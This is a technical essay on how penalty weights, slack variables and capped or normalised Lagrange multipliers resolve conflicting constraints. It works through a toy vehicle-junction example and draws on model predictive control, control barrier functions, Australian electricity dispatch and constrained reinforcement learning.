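With constraint A alone, the optimal multiplier is 1. At a penalty weight of 0.9, the reward for violating the constraint exceeds the penalty, so the vehicle always crosses fast. Weights of 1.1 and 1,000 both give $x=0.3$.

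A quadratic penalty, $(w/2)\,s^2$, is not exact. It grows so slowly near $s=0$ that the best policy always uses some slack if the limit reduces the reward. With constraint A alone and $w$ above about 1.43, the solution is $x=0.3+1/w$, which is 0.4 for a weight of 10 and 0.301 for a weight of 1,000. Adding a linear term fixes this. *BP-MPC* (2023), a method for tuning controllers, uses the penalty $c_1\|\epsilon\|_2^2+c_2\|\epsilon\|_1$, where $\epsilon$ is the vector of slacks, and notes that it is exact if $c_2$ is large enough.

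Some nonlinear problems have no exact linear penalty. For example, if the task is to maximise $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$, only $x=0$ is feasible, but the softened problem with weight $w$ has the solution $x=1/(2w)$, which is nonzero for every finite weight. This happens because the gain per unit of relaxation has no upper bound, as in the example with $x^2+1\le 0$ from Andrews and colleagues. *BP-MPC* therefore relies on calmness, a condition under which a small relaxation improves the objective by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the relaxation. The penalty weight must be at least that multiple. A feasible finite CMDP is a linear program, so it always has finite optimal multipliers, and large enough weights exist.

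Engineers rarely know the optimal multipliers, though, so positive slack in a solution may mean either that the limits conflict or that the weights are too low. Dropping the reward and minimising the total slack shows which is true, provided the solver finds the true minimum. At the junction with both constraints, the smallest total is 0.2, so no policy satisfies both.

### Three penalties on the same conflict

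If the limits conflict, every policy pays some penalty, and the weights remain part of the answer however large they are. With linear weights, the junction's objective is

$$x-w_A\max\{0,\,x-0.3\}-w_B\max\{0,\,0.5-x\}.$$

Between 0.3 and 0.5, raising $x$ by a small amount increases the reward by that amount, increases the collision penalty by $w_A$ times as much and reduces the blocking penalty by $w_B$ times as much. The slope of the objective is therefore $1-w_A+w_B$. If both weights are 10, the changes in the penalties cancel, leaving only the reward for crossing faster. The solution is then $x=0.5$, which violates constraint A by the whole gap of 0.2. The solution is the same if both weights are 1,000. The vehicle respects the collision limit only if $w_A$ exceeds $w_B$ by more than 1, so an engineer who gives both constraints the same large weight, intending to treat them equally, has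 in effect given up the collision limit.

Under the quadratic penalty $(w/2)(s_A^2+s_B^2)$, the solution is $x=0.4+1/(2w)$ for weights of at least 5. For a weight of 10, it is 0.45. As the weight grows, the reward for crossing fast has less influence and the solution approaches 0.4.

A third option is to penalize only the larger of the two slacks. The objective $x-w\max\{s_A,s_B\}$ has its maximum at $x=0.4$ for every weight above 1, because moving away from 0.4 in either direction increases one of the slacks.

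| Penalty | Weights | $x$ | Violation of A | Violation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 each | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Linear | 12 on A, 10 on B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic | 10 each | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 100 each | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Larger slack | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Linear penalties concentrate violation because each further unit of slack on the least-penalised constraint adds the same penalty as the first, so violating another constraint gains nothing. Under a quadratic penalty, a further unit adds $w$ times the slack already taken. Violating a second constraint slightly soon adds less penalty than violating the first one further, which spreads the violation. Penalising the maximum slack equalises the violations, since reducing any slack other than the largest doesn't lower the penalty.

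The combined linear and quadratic penalty in *BP-MPC* doesn't change the solution of a feasible problem, but it still spreads the violation across the constraints when they conflict. With $c_1=5$ and $c_2=10$, it gives exactly $x=0.3$ when only constraint A applies. When both constraints apply, the linear terms cancel and the quadratic terms give $x=0.45$.

Penalizing only the largest slack has a drawback that the junction example is too small to show. Suppose the vehicle can afterwards take a short cut past a school. It does so with probability $y$ and earns an extra reward of $y$. The limit is $y\le 0.2$, which doesn't conflict with any other constraint. But the junction already forces a largest slack of 0.1, so the vehicle can exceed the school limit by 0.1 without increasing the penalty, and the best solution is $y=0.3$. No weight on the largest slack prevents this, whereas separate linear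 weights of 10 would keep $y$ at 0.2.

The controller in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses one slack variable for all the soft constraints at each time step, which amounts to penalising the largest violation. Separate slacks would add variables and make the problem slower to solve. The paper also suggests scaling the shared slack differently for each constraint, because the constraints have different physical dimensions.

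Units affect all three penalties, as they do the multiplier methods, but the solution changes most abruptly with linear penalties. If collisions are again counted per ten crossings, a weight of 10 has the effect of 100 in the old units. The linear solution jumps from $x=0.5$ to $x=0.3$, which moves the entire violation from A to B. Penalizing the larger slack gives about 0.318 instead of 0.4. The scale of the reward also matters. If the reward for crossing fast were 100 instead of 1, linear weights of 10 would be too low, and the vehicle would always cross fast.

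### The cost of very large weights

An enormous penalty weight can make differences in reward smaller than the solver's tolerance. People may choose such a weight because a linear penalty needs only a weight above some unknown threshold. With weights of $10^9$ each, the junction's penalty is 200 million for every $x$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The rewards of these policies differ by at most 0.2, or one part in a billion of the penalty. A solver that stops at a relative accuracy of one part in a hundred million can return any of them.

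Quadratic penalties create a different problem because they force gradient methods to take small steps. At the junction, the curvature of the objective between the two limits is $2w$, and gradient ascent is unstable unless the step size is below $1/w$. A weight of 10,000 therefore requires a step size below 0.0001. A variable that affects only the reward, with a slope of 1, then needs about 5,000 steps to move by 0.5.

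In reinforcement learning, measurement noise causes large weights to reduce reward even on feasible problems. Suppose the learner applies the weight $w$ to the collision cost only when its latest estimate of that cost exceeds the limit, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With constraint A alone, the average penalty balances the reward when the estimate exceeds the limit in a fraction $1/w$ of the updates. This happens at $x\approx 0.236$ for a weight of 10, and at $x\approx 0.145$, less than half the allowed rate, for a weight of 1,000. Noise also weakens the tendency of linear penalties to concentrate violation on one constraint. With both constraints and weights of 10 each, the same noise moves the balance point from 0.5 to about 0.437.

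### Controllers that solve a new problem at every step

Control engineers have long used slack because their optimizers must produce an action on schedule. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller uses a model to predict several time steps ahead, computes the best sequence of actions, applies the first one, and solves the problem again from the new state. A disturbance or model error can leave the system in a state from which no sequence meets every constraint. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that the controller then has no action to apply, and the engineer must provide a second controller to take over. The paper instead includes a linear penalty for constraint violations in the objective, so the problem always has a solution.

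Engineers usually soften constraints on the system's state, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from an obstacle, and keep constraints on its inputs hard. *BP-MPC* does this because the controller can always satisfy the input constraints. Slack on an input would also be pointless in most machines, since a valve, for example, can't open further than fully open. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) softens the predicted constraints but adds a hard constraint on the first input, the only one the controller applies before solving the problem again. The friction-adaptive controller, by contrast, also softens its input constraints, because part of each input is an automatic correction that depends on the state.

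The choice of penalty also varies. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) describes quadratic penalties as common in MPC. These penalties aren't exact, so a controller with only a quadratic term will slightly exceed an active limit even in normal operation. Engineers can compensate by tightening the limit a little.

*Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022) presents HILO-MPC, a software toolbox that combines quadratic penalties with a cap on each slack. A cap rules out extreme violations but can make the problem infeasible again. At the junction, capping each slack at 0.05 raises the limits to 0.35 and 0.55. B then requires $x\ge 0.45$, which is 0.1 more than the other limit allows. The problem is feasible only if the caps add up to at least 0.2.

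High weights can also weaken a controller's guarantee that the system will return to its target after a disturbance, a property known as stability. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) examines several existing soft-constrained designs whose stability proofs use a quantity that must shrink at every step. The guaranteed decrease depends only on the distance from the target and does not grow with the penalty, so a large penalty can weaken the guarantee. The paper proposes a formulation that avoids this problem.

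### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller keeps the system safe by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so $h$ never becomes negative. At each moment, the controller solves a quadratic program to find the input that satisfies this condition and is closest to the one a driver or another controller requested.

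Some of these programs never need slack to stay feasible. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) considers robots whose velocities the controller can set directly. If the robots start inside the safe region, standing still satisfies every constraint, so slack can only change how they behave. The paper contrasts this with a pursuit problem, in which another agent's movement changes the barrier over time and the controller needs slack to keep the program feasible.

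A simple case shows the difference. A vehicle is 10 metres from an obstacle, $h$ is the gap in metres, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, so the gap may close at no more than 5 metres per second. If the driver requests 8 and the obstacle is stationary, the controller allows 5. Now suppose the obstacle approaches at 7 metres per second and the vehicle can't reverse. Even if the vehicle stops, the gap closes too fast, and the program is infeasible. With slack $\delta$ and a penalty of $p\delta^2$, the controller chooses the speed $u\ge 0$ that minimises

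$$(u-8)^2+p\,\delta^2,\qquad \delta=\max\{0,\;u+7-5\}.$$

For $p=1$, the vehicle drives towards the obstacle at 3 metres per second, although it could stop. For $p\ge 4$, the vehicle stops and the slack is 2, which no larger weight can reduce. The program returns a valid solution at every step until the obstacle hits the vehicle 1.4 seconds later.

### Why a solution is not a guarantee

*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) objects that slack guarantees that the program has a solution, but not that the resulting input is safe or brings the system to its target. Removing the slack restores both guarantees only in states where some input satisfies both the safety and stability conditions. In other states, the program is infeasible again.

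How much slack undermines safety depends on which constraint contains it. Many controllers combine a barrier with a second condition that requires steady progress towards a target, and soften only the second. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the system then stays safe but may not reach the target. This failure can be permanent, since *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) cites a result that no penalty weight guarantees even local stability in the standard version of this design. Softening only the progress condition is still preferable when safety matters more than progress, but it assumes that the safety constraints are compatible, and with several barriers they may not be. The unified analysis gives a sufficient condition for compatibility. Under this condition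 the dual problem stays bounded, which rules out an infeasibility certificate because one would make the dual unbounded.

When the barriers themselves can conflict, engineers soften them too. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) deals with uncrewed boats, which can start too close together or drift towards each other in wind and currents. The controller adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible and penalizes that slack heavily, so the boats move apart as quickly as they can. This is sensible once the boats are too close, because a controller without a solution wouldn't steer them apart at all.

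A safety guarantee needs a bound on the slack, which no choice of weight provides by itself. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) finds that a higher penalty can't eliminate the slack that results from limited braking. However, it proves that the slack never exceeds some maximum $\delta_m$. The barrier then satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}+\gamma h\;\ge\;-\delta_m,$$

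where $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ above, so a system that starts in the safe region never falls below $h=-\delta_m/\gamma$. If $h$ is the distance to another robot minus a required distance, an engineer can add $\delta_m/\gamma$ to the required distance and still keep the original one in the worst case. The price is that the robots stay further apart than necessary most of the time.

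Another approach is to design the barrier so that conflicts rarely arise. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier from recorded data while accounting for actuator limits. Its program includes a slack with a quadratic penalty, but the slack stayed close to zero throughout the experiments. This is good evidence about the tested tasks, but it does not bound the slack on other tasks.

The same objection applies to reinforcement learning. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, observe that a high penalty on violations produces policies that tend to avoid them, but typically without a strict guarantee. They propose an MPC controller that satisfies its constraints for every disturbance in a specified set, and they use reinforcement learning to tune it. The guarantee depends on the set containing every future disturbance, and they show that finite data can't establish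 this with certainty for a bounded set without further assumptions.

### Published penalties in electricity dispatch

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes the penalty weights it uses to run the electricity market in eastern and southern Australia. Every five minutes, it solves a linear program to set how much each power station should generate. The program minimises cost subject to the limits of the network and the generators, and it must match supply to demand in each region. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) explains that these constraints sometimes conflict, but the program must still find a solution. Each constraint therefore has slack variables, priced at a published factor times the market price cap, the highest price the market allows.

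The procedure works through a small conflict. Region 2 needs 300 megawatts. Its own generator can supply 100, and a line from Region 1 can safely carry 150, which leaves a shortfall of 50. With the July 2017 price cap of 14,200 dollars per megawatt-hour, the options are:

| Constraint to break by 50 megawatts | Factor | Penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output of Region 2's generator | 370 | $262.7 million |
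| Balance of supply and demand in Region 2 | 150 | $106.5 million |
| Limit on the line | 30 | $21.3 million |

The program sends 200 megawatts through the line, so the whole violation falls on the constraint with the lowest penalty. Splitting the shortfall equally between the line and Region 2's customers would cost 63.9 million dollars. AEMO reasons that briefly overloading a line is less serious than cutting off customers, and a generator can't exceed its physical maximum at all.

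The factors also keep the penalties from distorting a feasible dispatch. Power stations can't offer power above the price cap, so a penalty above the cap makes the program use all available offers before it breaks a constraint. AEMO can therefore set weights above the optimal multipliers without knowing them. A few minor constraints have factors below 1 because AEMO wants the program to break them more readily.

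AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) lists 49 types of constraint with a reason for the position of each. A selection shows the order:

| Constraint | Factor |
|---|---|
| Equipment that is out of service stays at zero | 1,160 |
| Limits that protect equipment after a fault | 360 |
| Balance of supply and demand | 150 |
| Stability limits of the network | 35 |
| Thermal limits of the network | 30 |
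| Reserves that control the grid's frequency | 4 to 10 |
| Equal treatment of equally priced offers | 0.000001 |

AEMO would therefore disconnect customers to keep equipment within its post-fault limits, but it would exceed an ordinary thermal limit to keep them connected. Stability limits rank above thermal limits because thermal limits usually apply over periods much longer than five minutes. The schedule also lists older factors, which were 20 for both stability and thermal limits. When the factors are equal, the cost of generation can determine which limit is violated, just as the reward breaks the tie at the junction.

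Even distinct weights don't guarantee the intended order, because breaking one important constraint may carry a smaller penalty than breaking several lesser ones. The reserve services that raise the grid's frequency have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, for a total of 37. AEMO set the factor for supply and demand at 150, just over four times that total, so that the program can give up all five services at four generating units before it disconnects customers. A conflict involving more units could still reverse the order. AEMO accepts a similar risk with the constraints on rationed generation. It ignores the cumulative effect of the reserve constraints to keep the factors small, and argues that such a conflict is unlikely.

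AEMO doesn't treat the penalties as real costs, so it removes them from the prices it publishes. In the two-region example, supplying one more megawatt in Region 2 would overload the line further, and the penalty for this raises the program's price there to 426,050 dollars per megawatt-hour. AEMO then raises the line's limit to 200.01 megawatts, just above the flow, and solves the program again. The price falls to 60 dollars, the offer price of Region 2's generator. AEMO publishes the new prices but keeps the dispatch from the first run.

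The weights can change. The market's rules require AEMO to consult participants on its procedure for relaxing constraints and to report when it uses that procedure. AEMO may also change factors during operation if the program produces an unreasonable result, but it must then issue a notice. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice introducing a constraint for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3, from 19 September 2025. Other factors may also have changed since 2024, because AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists an edition of the schedule dated 2 December 2025.

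Conflicts can be routine in such a system. In Western Australia, AEMO runs a separate market that also uses violation penalties. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) reports 9,127 relaxations between April and June 2025, counting a constraint once for each five-minute interval in which it was relaxed. About 30% of intervals had at least one relaxation. Limits on how fast a power station can increase its output accounted for 8,817 of the relaxations, and network limits for 201. Relaxations of these output limits fell from 4,467 in May to 89 in June, which suggests that most of them had a common cause. An operator can see this pattern because the program records which constraints were relaxed and when.

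## Capped and normalised multipliers as hidden trade-offs

AEMO publishes a price for breaking each constraint. Many reinforcement learning programs also set a penalty for violations, but only as a side effect of techniques that keep training stable. An engineer may cap the multiplier, make all the weights sum to 1, or let the multiplier's learning rate shrink. When the constraints conflict, each technique turns hard constraints into weighted terms in the objective. The problem statement still lists them as constraints, but their weights come from a settings file or from training itself.

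### Why a cap is a price on slack

A capped version of dual ascent keeps each multiplier between zero and a maximum $\lambda_i^{\max}$:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\min\big\{\lambda_i^{\max},\;\max\{0,\;\lambda_i+\alpha\,(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i)\}\big\}.$$

Dual ascent looks for the multipliers that make the Lagrangian smallest. For a fixed policy, multiplier $i$ appears only in the term $-\lambda_i(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i)$. If the cost is above the limit, this term is smallest at $\lambda_i=\lambda_i^{\max}$. If the cost is below the limit, the term is smallest at zero. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this all-or-nothing response for a single constraint. In both cases the term equals $-\lambda_i^{\max}v_i(\pi)$, where $v_i(\pi)$ is the violation, so the best policy solves

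$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i^{\max}\,v_i(\pi).$$

This is the softened problem with slack $s_i=v_i(\pi)$ and linear penalty weights $\lambda_i^{\max}$. The multipliers are found before the policy in this argument, but the order makes no difference in a finite CMDP, because the Lagrangian is linear in the visit frequencies and in the multipliers, and both range over bounded convex sets. A capped method that converges therefore solves the softened problem, even if its code contains no slack variable.

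At the junction, equal caps of 10 and equal linear weights of 10 both give $x=0.5$, which breaks the collision limit by the full 0.2. The multipliers settle at $\lambda_A=10$ and $\lambda_B=9$, where crossing fast and crossing slowly are worth the same.

Dual ascent with a step size of 0.1 reaches this result only on average. For the first 910 updates, the run is identical to the uncapped one, in which the vehicle soon crosses fast 40% of the time. Then $\lambda_A$ reaches its cap of 10, fast and slow crossings start to alternate, and the share of fast crossings rises to 50%. This raises the collision cost by a quarter, although the rewards, costs and limits have not changed.

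A cap's effect also depends on the constraint's units. Suppose the fire brigade records blocking in units twice as large, so that the cost is $(1-x)/2$ and the limit is 0.25. The same policies satisfy constraint B, but each violation of B now counts half as much, so a cap of 10 acts like a cap of 5 in the old units. Between the two limits, the slope of the objective is $1-10+5=-4$, so the solution jumps to $x=0.3$. The vehicle now meets the collision limit but exceeds the blocking limit by 0.2 in the old units. The multipliers are 6 for A and 10 for B.

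With equal caps of $C$, the answer flips once the new unit reduces B's numbers by more than a fraction $1/C$, which is 10% for caps of 10 and 1% for caps of 100. Raising both caps to make the limits stricter therefore makes the outcome more sensitive to the choice of units.

### Caps in recent papers

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) cap each multiplier as a routine step of its update. They train teams of up to ten simulated agents to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Their convergence theorem assumes a strictly feasible policy, but none exists in their experiments, because the collision limit is zero and no team can have fewer collisions than that. Each agent's multiplier therefore never falls, and it rises after every episode in which the agent collides until it reaches the cap.

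The agents act on the average of their multipliers, which limits the penalty further. If two agents in a team of ten keep colliding with each other and the other eight agents' multipliers stay at zero, the average can't exceed a fifth of the cap.

The paper's introduction lists collision avoidance as a constraint that cannot be traded off against reward. For its main results, however, the team sets the multiplier by hand after training and plots the trade-off between coverage and safety. With three agents, moderate multipliers gave 70% to 82% coverage at 93% to 99% safety. The plot is more informative than a single result at an unexplained cap because readers can see how much coverage and safety each multiplier gives.

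A cap can also come from the reward. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study networks that adapt to a new task from their history of rewards and costs, without further training. After each episode, their method updates a multiplier that makes costly actions less likely. To set the cap, they tried a range of fixed multipliers on training tasks and took the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of the return with no penalty. (The return is the total reward in an episode.)

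This rule keeps the agent useful, but it makes the penalty for a violation depend on how much return the agent would lose by acting safely, regardless of the harm the violation does. At the junction with constraint A alone, the agent keeps the whole reward if the fixed multiplier is below 1 and loses all of it if the multiplier is above 1. The rule would therefore choose a cap below 1, and the vehicle would always cross fast, even though the limit is feasible. The networks in the paper respond more gradually to the multiplier, so the effect should be milder for them. Kwon and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget.

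### Weights that sum to one

Roy and colleagues bound the weights by normalising them, which kept training stable in their experiment with an impossible constraint. Each constraint has an underlying parameter $z_k\ge 0$, and a softmax function converts these parameters into weights:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k=\frac{e^{a_0}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

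Here $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the reward and $a_0$ is a constant. The objective is $\lambda_0J(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k(J_{c_k}(\pi)-d_k)$.

No weight can exceed 1, but the weight on the reward can shrink towards zero. Suppose the junction's parameters start at zero, $a_0$ is zero, and each $z_k$ rises by 0.1 times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit (and falls when the cost is below it). The reward's weight falls from one third to about 0.12 after 100 updates and about 0.00002 after 1,000. The ratio $\lambda_k/\lambda_0=e^{z_k-a_0}$ acts as an ordinary multiplier, and it grows exponentially as $z_k$ rises steadily. Normalisation therefore limits the size of the updates but not the influence of the constraints relative to the reward.

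The formula also determines which compromise the method would reach under ideal training. What follows is a derivation, not a reported result. Because the weights sum to 1, the objective is a weighted average of the reward and the margins $d_k-J_{c_k}(\pi)$. The smallest possible average puts all the weight on the smallest of these numbers. If the weights can take any non-negative values that sum to 1, the policy at the saddle point therefore solves

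$$\max_\pi\;\min\big\{J(\pi),\;d_1-J_{c_1}(\pi),\;\dots,\;d_K-J_{c_K}(\pi)\big\}.$$

When the limits conflict, every policy has at least one negative margin. If the reward is never negative, the smallest of the reward and the margins is minus the largest violation, so the method minimises that violation. At the junction this gives $x=0.4$, with weights of one half on each constraint and zero on the reward. A softmax can only approach a weight of zero, so a real run would approach this point without reaching it.

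The result depends on the level of the reward. Subtracting 1 from the reward of both actions wouldn't change the solution of any feasible constrained problem, but here the reward becomes $x-1$, and the smallest of the three numbers is largest at $x=0.65$, where the reward and A's margin are both −0.35. The vehicle breaks the collision limit by 0.35 because of an arbitrary constant. The formula can also change the solution of a feasible problem. With A alone and the original reward, it gives $x=0.15$ instead of 0.3, because it balances the reward against the margin. If only the violations drive the parameters, as in the numerical run above, the method avoids both effects and still minimises the largest violation when the limits conflict.

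A simpler normalisation divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. *CSPO* (2026) explains that this preserves the gradient's direction and bounds its size, and *TCRL* (2026) includes it as a standard part of its training loss. Dividing by a positive number can't change which policy is best for a given multiplier, so the division adds no trade-off. But the multiplier still grows if the limits conflict, so the reward's weight shrinks towards zero.

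### Learning rates that let a constraint go soft

The multipliers can grow without bound only if the step sizes sum to infinity. If the steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, the multipliers converge to finite values whether or not the policy meets its limits.

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, introduced a method that adapts the multiplier's learning rate during training. They wanted soft constraints, because designers often set limits that the system can't meet and many violations are undesirable without being catastrophic. Their multiplier update is

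$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha_1e^{\eta}\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\},$$

where $\alpha_1$ is fixed and $\eta$ changes with training. After each update, the algorithm measures the critic's prediction error on a separate batch of data and adjusts $\eta$ to reduce that error.

One example is a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. When the constraint was feasible, the learning rate first rose, then fell once the policy met the limit. When the constraint was infeasible, $\eta$ decreased, the learning rate quickly approached zero, and the multiplier settled. From then on, the algorithm maximised return with an almost fixed penalty per unit of constraint cost. With an ordinary multiplier, the algorithm put more weight on the constraint and ended with a much lower return.

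The multiplier's final value depends on when the learning rate $\eta$ fades, which depends on the critic's errors, so nobody chooses it. The rule also does not test for feasibility. In the paper's formula, the direction of the change in $\eta$ depends on the sign of the critic's error, so the rate could in principle fade while a feasible constraint is still unmet. Suppose the step size starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% at every update. The steps then add up to 1, and at the junction with A alone $\lambda_A$ cannot exceed 0.7. The vehicle always crosses fast, although a multiplier of 1 would have met the limit.

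A frozen multiplier, unlike a capped one, also penalizes costs below the limit. If training at the junction stopped with multipliers of 3 and 1.5, the best policy would always cross slowly and would block the lane every time.

Later work has looked for multiplier updates that need less tuning. Yu and colleagues replace the learning rate with a one-dimensional search for the best multiplier. They first add a term $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to the objective, which makes the multiplier respond smoothly. With this term alone, the best multiplier is $\beta$ times the violation, and substituting it back gives a quadratic penalty of $(\beta/2)\,v^2$. Their full method adds a second signal that can raise the multiplier before the policy reaches its limit, and it still caps the multiplier. Their bound on the remaining violation assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists.

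Tuning by hand can also soften a constraint by accident. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several coupled constraints and found relatively stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001. A small gain isn't necessarily a problem, but if the junction's multipliers used only an integral term with that gain, $\lambda_A$ would need more than 1,400 updates to reach 1. A run that stopped earlier would look stable even though its policy always crossed fast.

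### How reports hide the outcome

Adding costs together can completely hide a conflict between their limits. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists difficulty with several costs as a weakness of the approach. An engineer might get round this by summing the costs and summing the limits. At the junction, the combined cost is 1 and the combined limit is 0.8, whatever the vehicle does. The penalty therefore no longer affects the choice of action, and the vehicle always crosses fast. The combined excess is 0.2, but the vehicle exceeds the collision limit by 0.7. If B's limit were 0.75, the combined figures would show no violation, because spare room under one limit would offset the excess over the other.

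Averaging cost over episodes also hides how often a method exceeds its budget. Kwon and colleagues reported both this frequency and the mean cost for each method. The table compares their method with Safe AD, the method it extends, on two tasks in which a simulated body must run without exceeding a hidden speed limit.

| Task and method | Episodes over budget | Mean excess in those episodes | Mean excess over all episodes |
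|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant, adaptive multiplier | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive multiplier | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

In Ant, the two methods have the same mean excess, but one exceeds its budget half as often and by twice as much when it does. In HalfCheetah, the adaptive multiplier has the lower mean cost but exceeds its budget more often. Which result is safer depends on whether harm comes mainly from the number of violations or from their size, and the averages alone don't show this trade-off.

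*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) similarly compares two settings of a PID controller on the CarPush task. Their average costs were nearly the same, at 35.3 and 34.7. The first setting had a violation rate of 51% and a violation magnitude of 19.2, while the second had a rate of 67% and a magnitude of 12.8.

Averages over states can also hide a conflict, as when an ambulance approaches at only one crossing in ten. So can averages over agents. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report the number of overlapping pairs of agents per step, averaged over steps and episodes. That figure can be the same whether all the agents in a team collide occasionally or a single pair collides constantly.

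A ranking by return alone favours whichever method gives up the most safety. At the junction, the reward equals the rate of crossing fast. The capped method with $x=0.5$ would therefore rank above the normalised method with $x=0.4$, and the difference in reward comes entirely from extra collisions.

Combining return and violation in one score introduces another price. Calian and colleagues rank methods by return minus 1,000 times the overshoot, which is the average excess over the limit. Their results average over four simulated tasks, several limits, and both feasible and infeasible cases:

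| Method | Return | Overshoot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 927.7 | 0.49 | 432.7 |
| Adapted learning rate | 921.2 | 0.24 | 677.9 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 648.4 | 0.17 | 478.6 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.1 | 906.8 | 0.27 | 641.4 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | 684.3 | 0.17 | 511.7 |

With a penalty weight of 1,000 on overshoot, the adapted learning rate clearly scores best. With a weight above roughly 3,400, the fixed multiplier of 1 would score higher. Calian and colleagues chose 1,000 because it is the maximum return on each task, so the weight reflects the scale of the reward and not the harm from a violation. Since the table shows return and overshoot separately, readers can apply their own weight, but they can't tell how much of the overshoot was unavoidable.

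*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes a score that allows no such trades. The *safe goal count* is the number of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and keeps every cost within its limit. In a maze with three rooms, the paper's method kept its average cost below the limit, but its safe goal rate was only a little over 30%. In the remaining episodes, the agent missed the goal, exceeded the limit or both, and the count doesn't separate these outcomes. It also can't rank compromises when the limits conflict. For example, if the limits require at least five of an episode's ten crossings to be fast but allow at most three, no episode can satisfy both, so every policy scores zero.

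### The case for bounded multipliers

Bounding the multipliers prevents the runaway growth that destabilises the actor and the critic. A cap is harmless if the problem is strictly feasible and the cap is high enough. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that Slater's condition bounds the optimal multipliers, so restricting the search to a large enough bounded set leaves the best value unchanged. When the constraints conflict, no optimal multipliers exist, so the argument no longer applies.

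Even then, a cap speeds up recovery after someone corrects the limits. Suppose the city drops constraint B after 10,000 updates. An uncapped $\lambda_A$ has reached 100.9 and takes 3,330 updates to fall to its correct value of 1. With a cap of 10, the fall takes 300 updates.

These are good reasons to use a cap, but they don't determine its value. Caps of 10 and 100 can both keep training stable, and deciding whether A and B should have the same cap requires a judgement about how bad collisions are compared with blocked ambulances.

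### Checks that reveal the trade

The simplest check is to list every constraint with its cost, limit and violation, in the original units. If the system runs in episodes, the list should also give the share of episodes that exceed each limit and the average excess in those episodes.

The final multipliers give more information about the cause. In the solution of a capped problem, the policy exactly meets any constraint whose multiplier is strictly between zero and its cap, and a violated constraint always has its multiplier at the cap. At the junction, the values 10 and 9 show that A is the violated constraint. Ma and colleagues treat an infinite multiplier as a sign of infeasibility, and the equivalent in a capped method is a multiplier at its cap. This sign is ambiguous, since the cap may be too low or training may be unfinished. The corresponding warning is a reward weight close to zero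 for normalised weights, and a rate close to zero while the violation persists for an adapted learning rate.

The most revealing check is to multiply one cost and its limit by 2 and train again. The solution of a feasible problem should stay the same. At the junction, the share of fast crossings changes:

| Method | Original units | A doubled | B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
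| Normalised weights, ideal training | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.433 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, no cap | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

If B's limit were 0.75, the capped and augmented methods would give 0.3 in every column. The engineer should rescale each cost in turn because, as the first row shows, doubling B alone would not reveal the trade-off. Doubling a cost is better than halving it, because halving also halves the effective cap and could push the cap below the multiplier required for a feasible problem.

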